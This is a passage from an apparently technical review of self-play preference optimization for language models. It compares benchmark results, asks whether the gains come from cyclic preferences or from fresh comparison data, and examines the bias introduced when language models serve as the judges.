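The method also works on a larger model, Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length, the starting model won 8.8% of comparisons, the DPO version mentioned earlier 33.4%, the Leader 35.0% and the Follower 44.6%. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model followed its instructions, DPO scored highest at 75.2%, followed by the Leader at 71.7%, the starting model at 67.5% and the Follower at 61.9%. DPO learned from a fixed set of answers by stronger models, while the Leader and Follower learned from verdicts on their own answers. This difference in data could account for much of the result.

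*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the approach by training a policy against several opponents. It reports gains over its baselines in following instructions, matching preferences and reasoning. It attributes these gains to accounting better for differences in people's preferences, although training against varied opponents could help even if everyone had the same preferences. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends self-play to diffusion models that generate images from text.

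### Cycles or fresh data?

Self-play differs from standard RLHF in at least two ways. It allows for cyclic preferences, and it keeps comparing new samples from the current policy. Comparing new samples can help even when a reward function explains every preference.

Swamy and colleagues give an example of the benefit of new samples. A model has to complete the sentence "The … orbits around the …", and the data show only that people prefer "moon, earth" to "moon, sun". Occasionally the model writes "earth" first. One policy then continues with "earth", while another corrects course with "sun". Both policies give the same probability to the two sentences in the data, so DPO can't distinguish between them. People comparing the policies' own outputs would easily see the difference. But a reward function fitted to those comparisons would also fix the problem.

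The SPO experiments partly control for the effect of fresh data, because the reward-based method also collected new comparisons throughout training. Freezing its reward partway through consistently lowered its performance. Fresh data therefore helps reward-based training, and comparing self-play with a frozen reward will exaggerate the benefit of dropping the reward. The number of comparisons doesn't explain SPO's results on the noise-free tasks either, since SPO used 1 million and the reward-based method used 2.5 million. Collecting either number from human raters would be impractical.

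Regular refitting can let a reward follow a cycle of preferences. In the three-route example, a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to equal numbers of comparisons ranks X first. If people instead compare pairs of routes drawn from the self-play policy after seven updates, when it chooses X 57.6% of the time, the fitted reward ranks Z first, 0.14 above X, with Y 0.45 below X. With pairs drawn after 23 updates, when the policy chooses Z 76.4% of the time, the fitted reward ranks Y first. Each fitted reward is transitive, but the top-ranked route changes from one refit to the next, following the cycle as SPO's rewards do.

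Swamy and colleagues accept that iterated RLHF or DPO may find the von Neumann winner on average if the reward changes often enough. In their three-option test, it did not find the winner, and refitting the reward faster made training unstable. SPO's practical advantage in that test may be that it has no separate reward network to update as the policy changes.

Education Dialogue controls for fresh data in another way. Both methods sampled new conversations from the current policy and used models fitted beforehand, so neither received extra labels from Gemini. MTPO's advantage must come from something else, though not necessarily from cyclic preferences. Gemini's preferences may not be cyclic even though the task has no written reward, and MTPO also beat RLHF in Car Dealer, where there were no cycles. The two methods may also have moved different distances from the reference policy, because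 the same β doesn't restrain a policy equally when it maximizes a reward and when it maximizes a win rate.

The published win rates show no cycles between whole policies. In Education Dialogue, Lang and colleagues compared eight policies, and each one beat every policy ranked below it. The same is true of the five policies in the Stackelberg tournament. Cycles between individual replies could still exist, since the win rates are averaged over many prompts.

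The win rates in Education Dialogue don't fit the Bradley-Terry model well, though. RLHF on complete conversations beat one single-turn version 60.1% of the time, and that version beat imitation alone 83.6% of the time. From these rates, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that RLHF on complete conversations would beat imitation alone 88% of the time, but it won only 78.8%. This is the milder failure described earlier, in which the policies can still be ranked.

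A cleaner experiment would compare a refitted reward model with a refitted preference model, using the same samples, number of labels and drift from the reference policy for both. It would also collect at least three replies to each prompt to find the prompts where preferences form real cycles. If cycles cause the gains, the preference model should do better mainly on those prompts.

### Models as judges

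Language models judged most of these results, and some of the judges had a part in the training:

| Experiment | Source of preferences in training | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Education Dialogue | Model fitted to Gemini Ultra's choices | Flan-T5 XL and Gemini Ultra |
| MT-Bench-101 | PairRM | GPT-4o mini |
| GSM8K and MATH | Preference model based on Llama 3 | Correct answers |
| Stackelberg tournament | Model fitted to human ratings | The same model |
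| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Critic model with 70 billion parameters | GPT-4 |

A policy that learns a judge's particular preferences will score well with that judge. MTPO-τ's lead over RLHF was larger when the judge was Gemini Ultra, which supplied the training preferences, than when it was Flan-T5 XL. That result is fair if the goal is to satisfy Gemini's preferences, as Lang and colleagues say it was, but it doesn't show that students would learn more. Munos and colleagues also used a language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge.

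Self-play needs thousands of comparisons, which small preference models can make with little compute. Wu and colleagues used PairRM both to train each policy and to choose its final version, so its errors could affect both steps. Their use of a separate judge, GPT-4o mini, reduces this problem, but the judge scored each turn from 1 to 10, which is a kind of reward. Such scores can show that the conversations improved, but not that the policy is harder to beat when preferences cycle.

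Measuring how well a policy does against its best rival requires finding that rival. In Wu and colleagues' gridworlds, an exact calculation finds it. For a language model, researchers could freeze the finished policy and train a challenger to beat it, as Littman did with his soccer players. A win rate against a few existing policies is a weaker test, because a rival trained to beat the policy might win far more often than they do.
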